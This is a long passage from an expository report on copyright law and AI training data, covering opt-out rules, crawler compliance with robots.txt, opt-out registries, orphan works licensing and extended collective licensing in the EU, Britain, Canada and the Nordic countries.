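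Schrepel objects that 18 of the 34 points in the opinion that make claims about the market cite no source. He doesn't think this makes those claims wrong, and calls several of them standard. His sharpest objection is to Szpunar's view that publishers have a strong bargaining position because they can block chatbots. The crawlers that fetch pages for Google's chatbot also index them for its search engine, so a publisher that blocks the crawlers may lose its readers. This affects live retrieval more than training, which publishers can refuse separately through Google-Extended.

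Google also argued that publishers who leave their articles open to crawlers implicitly agree to their use in chatbot answers. Szpunar rejected this, partly because blocking the crawlers has this disadvantage. His view of training does not depend on implied agreement. The law permits training on the articles of a publisher who does nothing, even though that publisher has not consented.

The Court's judges have begun to deliberate, and Hannes Snellman expects a judgment in 2027. The judges often follow their advocates general, and if they accept the advocate general's advice on admissibility, they will leave the question of training for another case. The European Copyright Society had also urged the Court to be cautious. Until the Court decides a case on training, national courts will have to work out the meaning of Article 4.

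### The case for the model

An opt-out exception moves costs from developers to owners, and it can also reduce the total. Take again the 2.5 million individuals who own half of the 10 million works, and suppose each would spend $25 worth of time making a reservation. If all of them objected, they would spend $62.5 million, as much as a developer would spend contacting them. But owners who don't mind training spend nothing. If one in ten objects, the total cost is $6.25 million, and no other developer has to repeat the search. An opt-out exception is efficient if most owners don't mind training and the others know how to object.

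In *The Battle for Data* (2026), a policy brief that Meta funded, Bartłomiej Biga, an economist at Krakow University of Economics, argues that countries with strict rules lose the chance to develop AI that understands their own language and culture. An opt-out exception avoids a licence for every item but still lets owners keep control, unlike a completely free exception. Japan and Singapore, for example, allow commercial mining without any general right to opt out. Biga also points out that copyright still applies to what a model produces.

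He acknowledges that there is no ideal balance. Easier access for developers means smaller direct benefits for owners, and he admits that an opt-out gives up some of the economic gains of unrestricted mining. He also thinks an opt-out needs standardised, machine-readable reservations to work. His argument about outputs is less convincing for owners who object to training itself, because a voice actor or illustrator may lose work to an AI model that never reproduces their recordings or pictures.

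### Britain and Australia

Since 2014, British law has allowed mining only for non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government proposed, as its preferred option, an exception that would allow commercial mining unless rightsholders opted out. It promised that the exception would depend on better transparency from developers and on simple technical means of reserving rights, neither of which existed yet.

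Musicians led the opposition to the plan. More than 1,000 of them released an album of recordings of empty studios in February 2025, and Paul McCartney and Elton John spoke out against it. Critics argued that owners would have to monitor the whole internet to keep a right they already had, and that small creators would be least able to do so. Some also cited the Berne Convention, which bars countries from making copyright depend on formalities such as registration. Defenders of opt-outs reply that a reservation affects only one exception, and that an owner who makes none keeps the rest of the copyright.

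The government's consultation drew more than 11,500 responses. Among people who answered through its online form, 88% wanted developers to need a licence in all cases, and only 3% supported the government's preferred option, an opt-out exception meant as a compromise. People who answer consultations are not a representative sample, and creators had campaigned for responses. But AI companies had mostly asked for a broader exception too. On 18 March 2026 the government announced that it no longer preferred the opt-out, but it did not adopt another option, so commercial developers who copy works in Britain still need permission.

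The British government abandoned its opt-out plan before it had the technical standards and transparency rules it had set as conditions, so the rejection does not show that an opt-out exception cannot work. It does show that people who already have a right to refuse see the same rule differently. EU lawmakers adopted Article 4 in 2019, before most creators had heard of generative AI, while British creators knew which companies wanted the exception.

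Australia may be about to repeat Britain's argument over opt-outs. Its government ruled out an exception for AI companies in October 2025. A year later, leaked slides showed that officials were testing opt-outs, according to IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026). The slides are not government policy, but they suggest that officials are still interested in the idea despite its defeat in Britain.

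## Do opt-outs work in practice?

A legally valid opt-out works only if the developer receives and follows it. An illustrator who wants no company to train on her pictures has to know that she can object and have a way to put a signal where her pictures appear. Copies on other people's sites need a signal too, and crawlers have to read and obey these signals. All of this has to happen before the developer trains its model. If any step fails, her work can end up in the training set.

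### Signals for places and signals for works

Most opt-out signals apply to a location on the web, as do a website's terms and conditions. A robots.txt file covers a site or some of its folders, regardless of who owns the pictures there, and it names crawlers, not purposes. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) describes two newer tools that do name purposes. The TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep) lets a site owner reserve text and data mining rights in a separate file, in a page's code or in the header that a server sends with the page. Content Signals, introduced by the network company Cloudflare in 2025, adds a line to robots.txt with separate preferences for search, AI answers and training.

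The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which turned robots.txt into a formal standard in 2022, started a working group in 2025 to agree on a common vocabulary for stating preferences about AI use and ways to attach it to web content. With such a vocabulary, an owner could object to AI training in general, which the publishers in the HowardsHome case failed to do.

Other signals are attached to the work itself. The illustrator can write her objection into the image file's metadata (information stored with the picture), but websites routinely strip metadata, so the objection often gets lost. Boniface de Champris (2026) makes this point for the technology industry in *Copyright & AI*, on a site run by the Computer & Communications Industry Association. Thomas Sullivan, a lawyer for rightholders, reports the same worry among copyright owners in a panel discussion that Rendle, Archer and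 colleagues (2025) published as *A Thousand Times No*. A registry avoids the problem by keeping the objection outside the file. The owner lists the works she does not want used for training, and developers check their collections against the list.

The EU Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO) compared the available opt-out tools in May 2025. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), it considered none of them ideal, mainly because none can enforce an opt-out by itself. The EUIPO accepted robots.txt as the de facto standard, but only as a stopgap, because the file is too imprecise.

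### Who manages to object?

Many more artists want to opt out than manage to. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 203 artists recruited through professional networks and social media groups. More than 97% wanted a way to block AI crawlers, but 59% had never heard of robots.txt. Only 38 knew of the file and had a personal website, and 11 of them used it. Most of the other 27 did not know how. Nine of the 38 had no control over the file.

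Artists in such networks probably worry about AI more than most, so the 97% may be too high for artists in general. But that makes their low use of robots.txt more striking, since they were the people most likely to have tried it.

Hosting explains much of the gap. Liu and colleagues also checked 1,182 websites of members of two American artists' associations, most of whom rent a ready-made site. ArtStation hosted about a fifth of the sites. It did not let artists edit robots.txt and listed no AI crawlers in it, although it put captcha-like tests in front of all automated visitors. Squarespace hosted another fifth and offered a switch against AI crawlers, which 17% of its artists had turned on. Carbonmade, a small host, blocked two AI crawlers for everyone. The Squarespace sites with the switch on and the Carbonmade sites together make up about 5% of the 1,182, leaving aside artists with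 smaller hosts or their own servers. The 11 users among the 203 surveyed artists are also about 5%.

Outside the arts, objections are even rarer. In October 2026 Lawenda crawled 3.4 million working websites under the national domains of Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany, looking for every kind of opt-out signal. About 1.3% objected to AI training, ranging from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. In every country, more than 93% of the objections were in robots.txt, with or without Content Signals, and TDMRep was the main signal for at most 1.73%. Fewer than one site in a thousand objected in its terms of use.

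These rates are probably too low, because Lawenda took his lists of sites from Common Crawl, a non-profit whose web archive many developers train on. Its crawler, CCBot, does not collect pages from sites that block it. To measure the effect, he drew 10,000 domains at random from the Slovak national registry. Of the working sites among them, 4.30% objected, compared with 2.94% of those on the Common Crawl list.

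A low opt-out rate across the whole web doesn't show that creators are indifferent. In Lawenda's five countries, only 0.19% of live Squarespace sites used the switch that 17% of the American artists had turned on. But the web includes businesses such as plumbers, which have little to protect on their sites and may want AI assistants to recommend them. The rate is also an unreliable measure of what owners want, because hosting companies' default settings produced 15% to 78% of the objections, depending on the country.

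### Since *Consent in Crisis*

*Consent in Crisis* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, audited the websites behind three large training collections. According to *terms.txt* (2026), the share of tokens in those collections covered by restrictions on AI crawlers rose from almost nothing to more than 5% between April 2023 and April 2024. Among the most actively maintained sites, it reached more than a quarter. Lawenda notes that the audit found restrictive rules on 26.5% of the 2,000 largest sources but on only 3.4% of a random sample.

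The audit predicted that restrictions would keep growing, but the evidence since then is more mixed. Liu and colleagues followed about 40,000 consistently popular sites until October 2024 and found that blocking surged, then increased slowly. Among the very largest sites, it fell slightly towards the end. Between August 2023 and October 2024, 484 sites removed their explicit block on OpenAI's GPTBot. Many of them belonged to publishers that had sold OpenAI a licence, such as Condé Nast and Dotdash Meredith. For these companies the opt-out worked much as its defenders say it should, since they refused first and then sold permission. A freelance illustrator with the same block on her site is unlikely to be offered a licence.

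Site owners can also object more precisely now. In Lawenda's data, 93% of the Czech objections and 86% of the Slovak ones covered training but not AI search. Most of these used Content Signals, which did not exist when the audit was published.

Popular sites in the five countries still objected 3.6 to 13 times as often as the rest. Lawenda also cites Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues, who found in 2026 that 60% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. A developer that honours every objection therefore loses a lot of reputable journalism and keeps most of the misinformation.

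### Do crawlers obey?

Robots.txt has no technical force, so a crawler that ignores the file can still download every page. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) tested whether crawlers obey it. The researchers gave one busy website at their university four versions of the file in turn, each for two weeks. The first set almost no limits, and the last banned all but eight crawlers, most of them run by search engines. A banned crawler that obeyed would fetch only robots.txt, so the researchers measured the share of each crawler's requests that went to that file.

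| Crawler | Operator | Requests that complied with the full ban |
|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI | 100% |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | 100% |
| Amazonbot | Amazon | 100% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | 20% |
| Applebot | Apple | 4% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | 3% |
| Headless Chrome | Various, mostly unknown | 1% |

The last row covers scrapers that run an ordinary browser without a window and do not identify themselves. Fifteen of the 47 crawlers in this part of the test never checked robots.txt.

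Crawlers identify themselves by name, and anyone can use a false name, so impostors may account for part of Apple's poor result. Liu and colleagues ran a similar test on their own websites and found that the crawlers of Apple, OpenAI, Anthropic and Common Crawl obeyed, but ByteDance's did not. GPTBot complied less with a partial ban. When Kim and colleagues left one folder open and closed the rest, only 31% of its requests followed the rules, while all of ClaudeBot's did. In both experiments, the training crawlers of OpenAI and Anthropic stayed out when a site blocked them completely, at least when they used their own names. Both experiments are more than a year old, and neither could identify who ran the anonymous scrapers.

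A developer can also get a page without crawling the site, by downloading Common Crawl's archive, which is open to anyone. Among the sites that block AI crawlers by name, Lawenda found that only 18% in Hungary and 53% in Poland also block Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot. The archive goes back to 2008, and CCBot checks robots.txt only on the day it visits. A site that objected in 2024 may therefore have fifteen years of pages in the archive, and the objection will protect them only if the developer checks the site's current robots.txt before training.

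### What honouring objections costs the developer

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, ran this check on FineWeb-Edu, a public training dataset of web pages drawn from Common Crawl. They removed every page from sites that blocked any of a list of AI crawlers in January 2025, which cut the dataset's tokens by 8%. They then trained two small language models with 1.5 billion parameters each, one on 100 billion tokens from the full dataset and the other on 100 billion from the filtered version.

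On ten standard tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on everything averaged 42.5% and the filtered model averaged 42.8%. Chance affects such scores, since the filtered model scored five points higher on one of the tests. When the researchers also removed 1,158 news publishers, as if the whole industry had objected, the average was 42.6%.

The filtered model did do worse on facts from tables and lists, on false claims that people had written to mislead it, and on medicine. When the researchers continued training a filtered model on 1.7 trillion tokens in total and put the blocked medical pages back in, its score rose from 61.4% to 63.0% on questions from biomedical research and from 44.5% to 46.9% on public health and science questions. After only 100 billion tokens, the medical pages had made no clear difference.

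These results make it hard for developers to argue that respecting robots.txt would ruin their models. But the models tested were far smaller than commercial ones, and the effect may grow with size. *Apertus* (2025) presents open Swiss models with 8 and 70 billion parameters that were built to respect opt-outs, which suggests that the approach is practical at a larger scale. Measuring the effect on performance at that scale would require training a second model of the same size with the blocked pages included.

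Developers also lose little by respecting opt-outs, partly because few owners object. Fan and colleagues removed 8% of the text and suspect that text from many smaller publishers made up for the large ones that had opted out. If opting out became easy and most creators did it, developers could lose much more.

The loss was also small for a reason that is worse for owners. The *New York Times* had objected on its own site, and the developer in this experiment had honoured the objection, but many of the newspaper's articles stayed in the collection because other websites had republished them. Filtering reduced the share of documents containing a long passage that matched the newspaper's site by only about a quarter, from 0.354% to 0.267%.

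### The proposed EU registry

A registry of works could catch those copies wherever the developer found them. In March 2026 the European Parliament called on the EUIPO to become the trusted intermediary that manages opt-outs, according to Wolters Kluwer. The European Commission had already ordered a study, which found a registry technically feasible and proposed a pilot, according to *EU study backs copyright registry pilot for AI training opt-outs* (Preiss, 2026). The pilot would begin with a central search tool linked to the industry or national bodies that handle the registrations. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *TDM registry* describes the registry as a complement to other opt-out signals, which owners could still use.

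Fingerprinting software would recognise the works by their content. It reduces a picture or recording to a short code, and similar files produce similar codes. The illustrator, or a CMO acting for her, would register the code of each drawing. A developer would compute codes for the pictures it had downloaded, look them up and delete the matches. Renaming a file or stripping its metadata would not prevent a match, and according to Pinsent Masons the method can also recognise reformatted content.

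Matching software sometimes removes pictures that nobody objected to, which harms the developer, and sometimes misses pictures whose owners opted out, which harms the owners. Suppose a developer checks 5 billion pictures and the software wrongly matches one in 10,000. The developer loses 500,000 pictures, or 0.01% of its collection, which it can do without. An owner whose cropped or redrawn picture the software misses has no way of knowing, so it would make sense to set the software to delete in doubtful cases.

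It is harder to establish who owns a work, because a fingerprint identifies a drawing but not the person entitled to object to its use. IP Helpdesk's *New EUIPO Study Paves the Way for Easier Access to Copyright Information* (2026) reports the EUIPO's 2026 finding that information on works, authors and rightholders is spread over many unconnected databases. In music, the registry would also have to connect a composition with its recordings, which have different codes and often different owners. Daan Archer, whose company built an opt-out system for the music societies of Ireland and Finland, told Rendle's panel that he had to link these rights first.

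The technology industry has so far objected to a related plan. Early in 2026 the Commission asked which machine-readable formats to put on a list of generally agreed opt-out tools, which companies that signed the EU's code of practice would follow. De Champris argues that none of the seven candidates is suitable, and that requiring TDMRep or metadata in files would fragment the web and raise costs. He also complains that the Commission left technology trade associations out of its workshops, and he wants bodies such as the IETF to set the standards. His point that metadata gets lost is an argument for fingerprints, but his point that metadata cannot reliably show who owns a work also applies to a registry.

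Some rightholders are also unenthusiastic about a registry. STM, the trade association of scientific publishers, warns in *EU Commission publishes feasibility study on TDM right reservation registry* that one would be expensive to build and maintain and would not settle whether AI companies comply. Archer's experience supports the worry about compliance. His team telephoned 180 AI companies to tell them about the opt-outs it had collected, and half did not answer. Creative Commons, the non-profit behind the best-known open licences, is more hopeful. In *Key Issues* (2026), it asked the Commission for a common standard and an EU registry.

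STM's objection is more serious. A registry would make objections easier to find, and developers could no longer plausibly claim that they had not known about them. But owners would still need to find out that a company had used their work, and published training summaries are rarely detailed enough to show this. Photographers with 50,000 pictures would also need a way to register them in bulk, probably through an agency or a CMO.

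### Removing a work from a finished model

Many owners will object only after a developer has trained on their work. The developer can easily delete a picture or book from its stored collection, but not from a trained model, which has no separate place for each work. During training, every document slightly changes a huge number of the same weights, and later documents change them again, so nobody can pick out one work's share in the finished weights. A novel of 100,000 words, for example, comes to about 130,000 tokens, which is one token in 77 million in a training run of 10 trillion.

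The only certain way to remove the novel is to retrain the model without it, and no developer will pay for a second full training run for one novelist. On Rendle's panel, Ali Sternburg of the Computer & Communications Industry Association raised both the cost and the environmental impact of retraining.

Researchers are also working on machine unlearning, which Fan and colleagues list among the methods for models that have already learned from copyrighted text. Typically, the developer trains the model a little further to make a novel's sentences less likely, while training on other text to preserve the model's general abilities. Success is difficult to define because the model has also learned the plot and characters from reviews, summaries and quotations that the developer may lawfully use. It is also difficult to check, because a model that no longer continues the first chapter when asked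 might still produce the text in response to a different question.

A cheaper method is to leave the model unchanged and filter its answers to remove passages that match the novel. Filters help against the kind of copying GEMA complained of in its German case, although Wolters Kluwer notes that even the best current techniques cannot rule it out. Filters do not help a novelist who objects to the training itself, because the company still sells a model trained on her book.

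Her objection can still keep the book out of the next training run, but only if the developer rechecks its old collections. Even then the book may have some influence, because developers also train new models on text that their older models generated.

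## What can be done when the owner cannot be found?

An opt-out protects only owners who can use it. Nobody will object on behalf of orphan works, such as a 1950s novel whose publisher went bankrupt and whose author left no known heirs, or a photograph that has lost its caption. When the British government launched a licensing scheme for orphan works in 2014, it estimated that the country's museums, libraries and archives held about 91 million of them (*UK opens access to 91 million orphan works*).

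Under the EU's opt-out exception, a developer with lawful access may train on orphan works, because a missing owner does not opt out. In Britain, commercial training needs permission, and the developer has nobody to ask. Open Future (2025), a think tank that supports opt-outs, told the British government that requiring permission for all data mining would create "a massive orphan works problem", since most owners of online works do not actively manage them. Several countries already have orphan works laws, but legislators wrote them with libraries, publishers and film-makers in mind.

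### The EU's exception for libraries

*Directive 2012/28/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012) lets libraries, museums, archives, educational establishments and public broadcasters use orphan works from their collections. It covers books, newspapers, magazines, films and sound recordings first published or broadcast in the EU. It covers photographs only if they are part of one of these works, like the pictures in a magazine.

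Before using a work, the institution must make a diligent search, which means looking for the owner in good faith in the sources suited to that kind of work. Each country draws up its own list of sources. The European Commission's *Report on the application of the "Orphan Works Directive" 2012/28/EU* (2022) counts 25 sources on Finland's list and 229 on Germany's. Some countries require institutions to check every source listed.

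If the search fails, the work goes into a public database run by the EUIPO, and every member state must treat it as an orphan. A library in Lisbon can therefore rely on a search by one in Vienna. The institution may copy the work to digitise, index, catalogue, preserve or restore it, and may put it online. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2012/28*, the institution may earn money from these uses only to cover the costs of digitising and providing access.

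The institution pays nothing in advance, so no money is set aside for the missing owner. An owner who returns can end the work's orphan status, and the institution then needs her permission to keep using the work. It also owes her fair compensation for past use. In some countries the two sides negotiate the amount, and a court or public authority sets it if they cannot agree.

The EU's orphan works database held 18,649 works in June 2020 and 7,597 on 5 October 2022. British organisations had recorded 61% of the earlier total, and their entries were removed after Brexit. Even the higher figure is very low. Wolters Kluwer's *The Orphan Works Directive is broken but the Commission won't fix it* quotes a study for the Commission that describes the registered works as "a tiny proportion" of the orphans in EU collections.

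The Commission's main explanation is the burden of searching for owners. In a survey for the study, 66% of respondents had serious trouble with the accessibility and quality of sources, and 55% with their number. Some of the required sources were irrelevant to the work in question. Institutions also worried about how much compensation they might owe, and many lacked the money, staff or equipment to digitise on a large scale, a shortage that no copyright reform would fix.

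Of the 40 respondents who answered a question about how often owners end a work's orphan status, 85% said never or rarely. Some stakeholders told the Commission that this shows the searches are thorough, while others said that owners do not know their works are being used. Both explanations fit the figures, so the fact that few owners come forward is weak evidence that missing owners would agree to the use.

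### Licences from a public authority

In Britain and Canada, a public authority instead grants licences in the missing owner's place. Anyone may apply, including companies, and the use may be commercial.

In Britain the authority is the Intellectual Property Office (IPO). The UK Intellectual Property Office's *Copyright* guidance, updated in December 2025, and its *Orphan works licensing scheme overview for applicants* describe the process:

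1. The applicant makes a diligent search for each rightholder whose permission it needs. It can reuse a search from an earlier successful application for up to seven years.
2. It applies online for up to 30 works at a time and pays an application fee of between £20 for one work and £80 for 30.
3. The IPO lists the works on a public register, checks the search and considers whether the use is appropriate.
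4. The applicant pays a licence fee. For commercial uses the IPO sets it by looking at prices for similar works with known owners, and for non-commercial uses it is 10 pence a work.
5. The licensee may use the work in the UK for up to seven years, must credit the creator if it knows the name, and may not pass the licence on to others.

The 2014 regulations, as published by WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, require the IPO to keep the licence fee in a separate account for at least eight years. An owner who comes forward in that time receives a sum equal to the fee, but the licence normally runs to the end of its term. After eight years the IPO may spend the money on running the scheme, and any surplus on social, cultural or educational projects. An owner who comes forward later receives whatever payment the IPO considers reasonable.

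If the IPO licensed a poet's work for a free exhibition and she later came forward, she could therefore receive 10 pence and be unable to stop the use for several years. Under the EU directive she could stop it, but she might have to argue over compensation.

In Canada, the Copyright Board has granted licences since 1989. The Board's *General Information* says that applying is free, that the applicant must have made reasonable efforts to find the owner, and that the licence is valid only in Canada and for a fixed period. The Board sets the fee. According to *Understanding the Unlocatable Copyright Owners Licensing Program* (Bonin, Péloquin and Demers, 2025), if a CMO recommended the amount, the licensee pays the CMO, which may spend the money for its members' benefit but promises to reimburse the owner. Otherwise the licensee pays the owner on request. Owners can collect until five years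 after the licence expires. Access Copyright, a CMO that licenses text and images, lists the people whose royalties it is holding in *Unlocatable Copyright Owners* and continues to look for them.

Canada's rules do not help an applicant who has found the owner but received no reply. Bonin and colleagues summarise this as "Unreachable is not unlocatable". A developer that writes to a million bloggers and hears back from 50,000 could not ask the Copyright Board to license the rest.

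### How many licences?

The British scheme granted 27 licences for 247 works in its first twelve months, the UK Intellectual Property Office (IPO) reports in its *Orphan works* review. Non-commercial users licensed 212 of those works for £21.20 in total, and commercial users paid £7,980.77 for the other 35. The IPO's *Orphan works licenses in the UK* (2020) counts 222 applications covering 1,074 works up to August 2020. The IPO had refused none, but applicants had withdrawn 49, so it had granted at most 173 licences in almost six years. The 1,074 works are about one in 85,000 of the estimated 91 million orphan works. Twenty people had claimed to own a licensed work or one under application, and the IPO had paid none of them, for reasons it did not give.

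The Canadian figures are similar. Bonin and colleagues count 344 applications from 2012–13 to 2024–25, which led to 77 licences and 29 refusals. Applicants withdrew or abandoned the other 238, and in about 112 of those cases (47%) they did so because someone had found the owner, so more applications ended this way than in a licence. Finding the owner is a success for a film-maker who wants one song, because she can now ask for permission, but repeating the process for every work in a training set would be hopeless. Excess Copyright (2014), a Canadian lawyer's blog, counted 277 licences between 1989 and May 2014, so the pace of licensing has not picked up with the internet.

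### Could these schemes license AI training?

None of the three schemes appears to have licensed AI training. The EU exception could not, because it does not allow copying for training and AI companies are not among the bodies that may use it. It may still help developers indirectly, because once a library puts an orphan novel on an open website, a company can probably mine the text under the opt-out exception, unless someone entitled to reserve the rights has done so.

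British law is more permissive. The IPO can license any act that copyright restricts, including commercial copying, and it quotes prices on request for uses that are not on its form. But the licence terms are poorly suited to AI training. A developer seeking licences for 10 million works would have to submit more than 333,000 applications and pay about £26.7 million in application fees, plus the cost of searching for the owners. The licence covers only the UK, while developers offer their models worldwide.

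The seven-year limit is a further problem because the licensee must stop using the work when the licence ends. A publisher can stop printing a book, but if courts decide that a trained model contains copies of the works it was trained on, the developer might have to withdraw the model.

Canada's Copyright Board can license the copying of published works only, and the law does not count works that have appeared only online as published. This excludes videos released only on YouTube, photographs posted only on social media and newspaper articles that never appeared in print. In 2017 the Board refused a film-maker a licence for three YouTube clips for this reason. Most of the web pages that developers scrape would be ineligible for the same reason.

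Even for printed books, the Board may refuse a licence if the use goes against the author's values, an approach Bonin and colleagues describe as "stepping into the owner's shoes". This protection is sensible when someone wants to use one poem in one film, but for AI training, officials would have to guess a missing author's view on a question that divided the writers in the ALCS survey.

### Pictures without credits

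Photographers have long feared that orphan works laws would treat their pictures as ownerless. Websites often strip out metadata, so a working professional's picture can look like an orphan. Stop43, a British photographers' group, responded to the new law with "You think you own your own photographs? NOT FOR LONG" (The 1709 Blog, 2015).

As photographers had expected, most of the works in the British scheme's first year were still images (229 of 294). But the numbers were small, and the IPO checked each search. Applicants also had to upload the picture, which gave a photographer some chance of recognising it. The EU avoided the problem by leaving stand-alone photographs out of its directive. The Commission considered adding them in 2022, but it expected strong resistance from the image sector and decided against it.

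The risk would be much greater if developers could clear pictures in bulk, because they would automate the search. A program that only read each file's metadata would label every picture without metadata an orphan. A better program would also search the web for other copies and check picture agencies' catalogues, but it would still make mistakes. If a developer labelled 5 million pictures as orphans and a careful search would have found the owners of 1% of them, 50,000 pictures would be in the training set by mistake. Their photographers would be unlikely to notice, because a model, unlike an exhibition, does not display the pictures it uses. The law could limit the harm by not counting missing metadata as evidence that a work is an orphan.

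### Clearing whole collections

Articles 8 to 11 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive cover out-of-commerce works, which people can no longer buy through ordinary channels or never could. A library has to check only whether a work is still sold, not who owns it. It can assess a set of works together, such as a shelf of trade magazines from the 1960s, if it is reasonable to presume that all of them are out of commerce.

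The library or other heritage institution then asks a CMO for a licence to copy the works and put them online for non-commercial purposes. If the CMO is sufficiently representative of the owners of such works, the licence also covers non-members, as in extended collective licensing. If no such CMO exists, an exception lets the institution put the works on a non-commercial website without a licence.

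In both cases, details of the works must appear on an EUIPO portal at least six months before the works go online. Owners can exclude their works at any time, even after the use has begun. The publicity requirement also responds to a 2016 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that a French scheme for out-of-commerce books did not make sure that authors heard about it.

If a library wants to put 10,000 old books online and a diligent search takes two hours a book, the searches would take 20,000 hours, or about eleven years of one person's work. The library would still have to leave out every book whose owner it found but who did not reply. One collective licence can cover all 10,000 books, including those.

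*Barriers to licensing out-of-commerce works under Article 8* (Dreyling, 2026) reports that institutions had registered 2.72 million works on the portal by April 2026, more than 350 times the number of orphan works in the EUIPO's database in 2022. The vast majority came from Slovakia, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands and Germany, and registered works are not necessarily online yet. Wolters Kluwer's *Out-of-commerce regime does not solve access to 20th century heritage* finds that material from 1950 to 1999 still makes up only 10.43% of Europeana, the EU's online collection of cultural heritage.

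Dreyling wrote the report for COMMUNIA, a group that campaigns for wider access to culture, after a meeting with seven practitioners from six countries. The report is therefore better evidence of the problems that can arise than of how common they are. The German agreement for written works took four years to negotiate. Its fees are up to €50 for a book from the late 1980s and €12.50 even for works more than 70 years old. At the lower price, the library with 10,000 books would pay €125,000 for works that may have no commercial value.

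In Sweden, a CMO told a university library that it had no mandate from rightholders to license out-of-commerce works and no plans to offer such licences. It had earlier sold a collective licence for educational uses, which suggested that it was representative. If it was, the library could not rely on the exception, which applies only where no representative CMO exists. In Slovenia, where no CMO represents literary works, the National and University Library routinely uses the exception and checks each work itself. A library can be worse off with an unwilling CMO than with none. COMMUNIA wants the exception to apply whenever suitable licences are not reasonably available, which would give CMOs a reason to negotiate.

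The out-of-commerce rules do not allow anyone to license commercial AI training, and some recent licences require the institution to reserve the works it puts online against commercial data mining. Dreyling objects that CMOs "clearly lack the mandate" to do this for non-members, who own most of the works. The objection is a good one as far as authority goes, but without the reservation, putting a forgotten novel online would probably make it available for training, which its author never agreed to either. The reservation does her little harm, because she can still license the novel herself if she comes forward.

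### Coverage and the missing owner

None of these schemes would give a developer much of what it wants. The British and Canadian schemes could in principle cover some training data, but applications to the British one covered fewer than 200 works a year on average up to 2020, and the Canadian Board grants about six licences a year. The out-of-commerce rules cover millions of works, but only those in the collections of heritage institutions and only for non-commercial purposes.

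Missing owners are poorly represented under all of these schemes. Under the orphan works schemes, nobody has a mandate from the owner, so an official or a librarian has to look after her interests. In Canada, the CMO that recommends the fee may also get to spend it, so it has an interest in the price and little reason to find her. The out-of-commerce rules require a representative CMO, but the directive doesn't define "representative". Dreyling reports that Estonia requires a "vast majority" and Germany a "sufficiently large number". A library can't tell from either phrase whether a writers' society can speak for people who wrote pamphlets in the 1950s, many of whom were not professional writers and never joined a society.

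A diligent search gives more individual care to owners who belong to no collecting society, because someone has to look for them before using their work. The out-of-commerce rules replace the search with a notice on a website, which few heirs of forgotten authors will ever read. However, those heirs can exclude the work at any time, whereas under British law they must wait until the licence runs out. The out-of-commerce rules are fair when a library puts old magazines online without charge, since the owners lose little income and can end the use by asking. A developer could not offer the same terms for training, because excluding a book does not remove it from a finished model.

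## How can a collective licence bind people who never joined?

When a library licenses out-of-commerce books from a collecting society, the licence can also cover authors who never joined that society. EU lawmakers took this idea from the Nordic countries, which had developed extended collective licensing (ECL) for radio almost sixty years earlier. By 2021, 14 EU countries allowed licences that bind non-members in at least one field, according to the European Commission's *Report on the use of collective licensing mechanisms with an extended effect* (2021).

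### Music that nobody could clear

Around 1960, Nordic public broadcasters had licences from their national music societies, but these covered only the societies' members. To play other music legally, a broadcaster had to identify the non-members among the many composers it played and negotiate with each of them. *Extended Collective Licensing for Use of Copyrighted Works for Machine Learning* (Axhamn, 2025) reports that the broadcasters instead played music without checking, while the societies tolerated this and promised to cover any damages that non-members might claim. But playing a non-member's song was still an infringement, and the societies could not protect the broadcasters from criminal penalties.

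The broadcasters first asked for a compulsory licence, which would have required composers to permit broadcasting in return for payment. The rightholders' organisations and the committee drafting the law refused. They thought it cut too deeply into the exclusive right and favoured broadcasters over other users. They also argued that the broadcasters could afford to look for non-members, but the law they then accepted did not require that search.

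The broadcasters' second proposal was for the law to extend their agreements with the societies to non-members. The Swedish law professor Svante Bergström coined the term "extended collective licence" for this. The Centre for Information and Innovation Law (2022), a Danish research centre, points out that the idea also exists in Scandinavian labour law.

The first extended collective licensing provisions left out works written for the stage, because broadcasters could get permission for those directly from the owners (Axhamn 2017, *The Consistency of the Nordic Extended Collective Licencing Model*). Non-members could exclude their works. Even if they had not, a broadcaster with special reasons to think that an owner would object had to leave the work out.

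Swedish legislators faced a similar choice in 1980 over photocopying in schools, and again rejected both a free exception and a compulsory licence. They expected free negotiation to bring authors more money, since a society that can refuse to sign can hold out for a better price. But negotiations can fail and leave schools with no licence, so the legislators added rules on mediation.

### How the extension works

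Suppose a school authority wants its teachers to copy poems for their classes, including work by a poet who has never joined a collecting society. The authority negotiates the fee and the amount of copying with a collecting society, and either side can walk away. If they do not agree, there is no licence for the law to extend to the poet's work, so the teachers may not copy it on this basis.

The CMO must be representative. In Norway, for example, it must represent a substantial number of the creators of the kind of work being licensed, according to Kopinor's *Extended collective licence*. The condition is there so that many authors have accepted the terms before the law imposes them on anyone else, though representativeness is difficult to measure.

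The law then extends the agreement, with the same limits, to works of the same kind by non-members, including foreign ones. If the CMO allowed teachers to copy up to ten pages of a book, they may copy up to ten pages of the poet's book. The school does not need to check whether she is a member, and she cannot sue it for copying within those limits.

The CMO must treat a non-member the same as its members when it shares out the money. Legislators added this rule for photocopying because schools paid a lump sum and nobody recorded every poem a teacher copied. The CMO's internal rules therefore decided who received what, and non-members had no say in those rules.

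She can also claim individual remuneration, even if the CMO spends the fees on something other than payments to individuals. But she has to prove how much the teachers copied, which Axhamn thinks probably makes the right more theoretical than practical.

Finally, she can exclude her poems. In Denmark, Sweden and Finland she can tell either the CMO or the user. The European Commission reports that in most EU countries with such licences, the exclusion takes effect at the end of the calendar year. The school may therefore keep copying for months after she objects. Some countries let owners exclude single works, while others only let them exclude a whole category.

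The 1980 law dropped the duty to avoid works whose owners would probably object, so a non-member who wants to stay out has to act. The Centre for Information and Innovation Law calls the system compulsory for non-members. That is accurate as long as the poet does nothing, and especially if the poet never hears about the licence.

### Listed uses and general provisions

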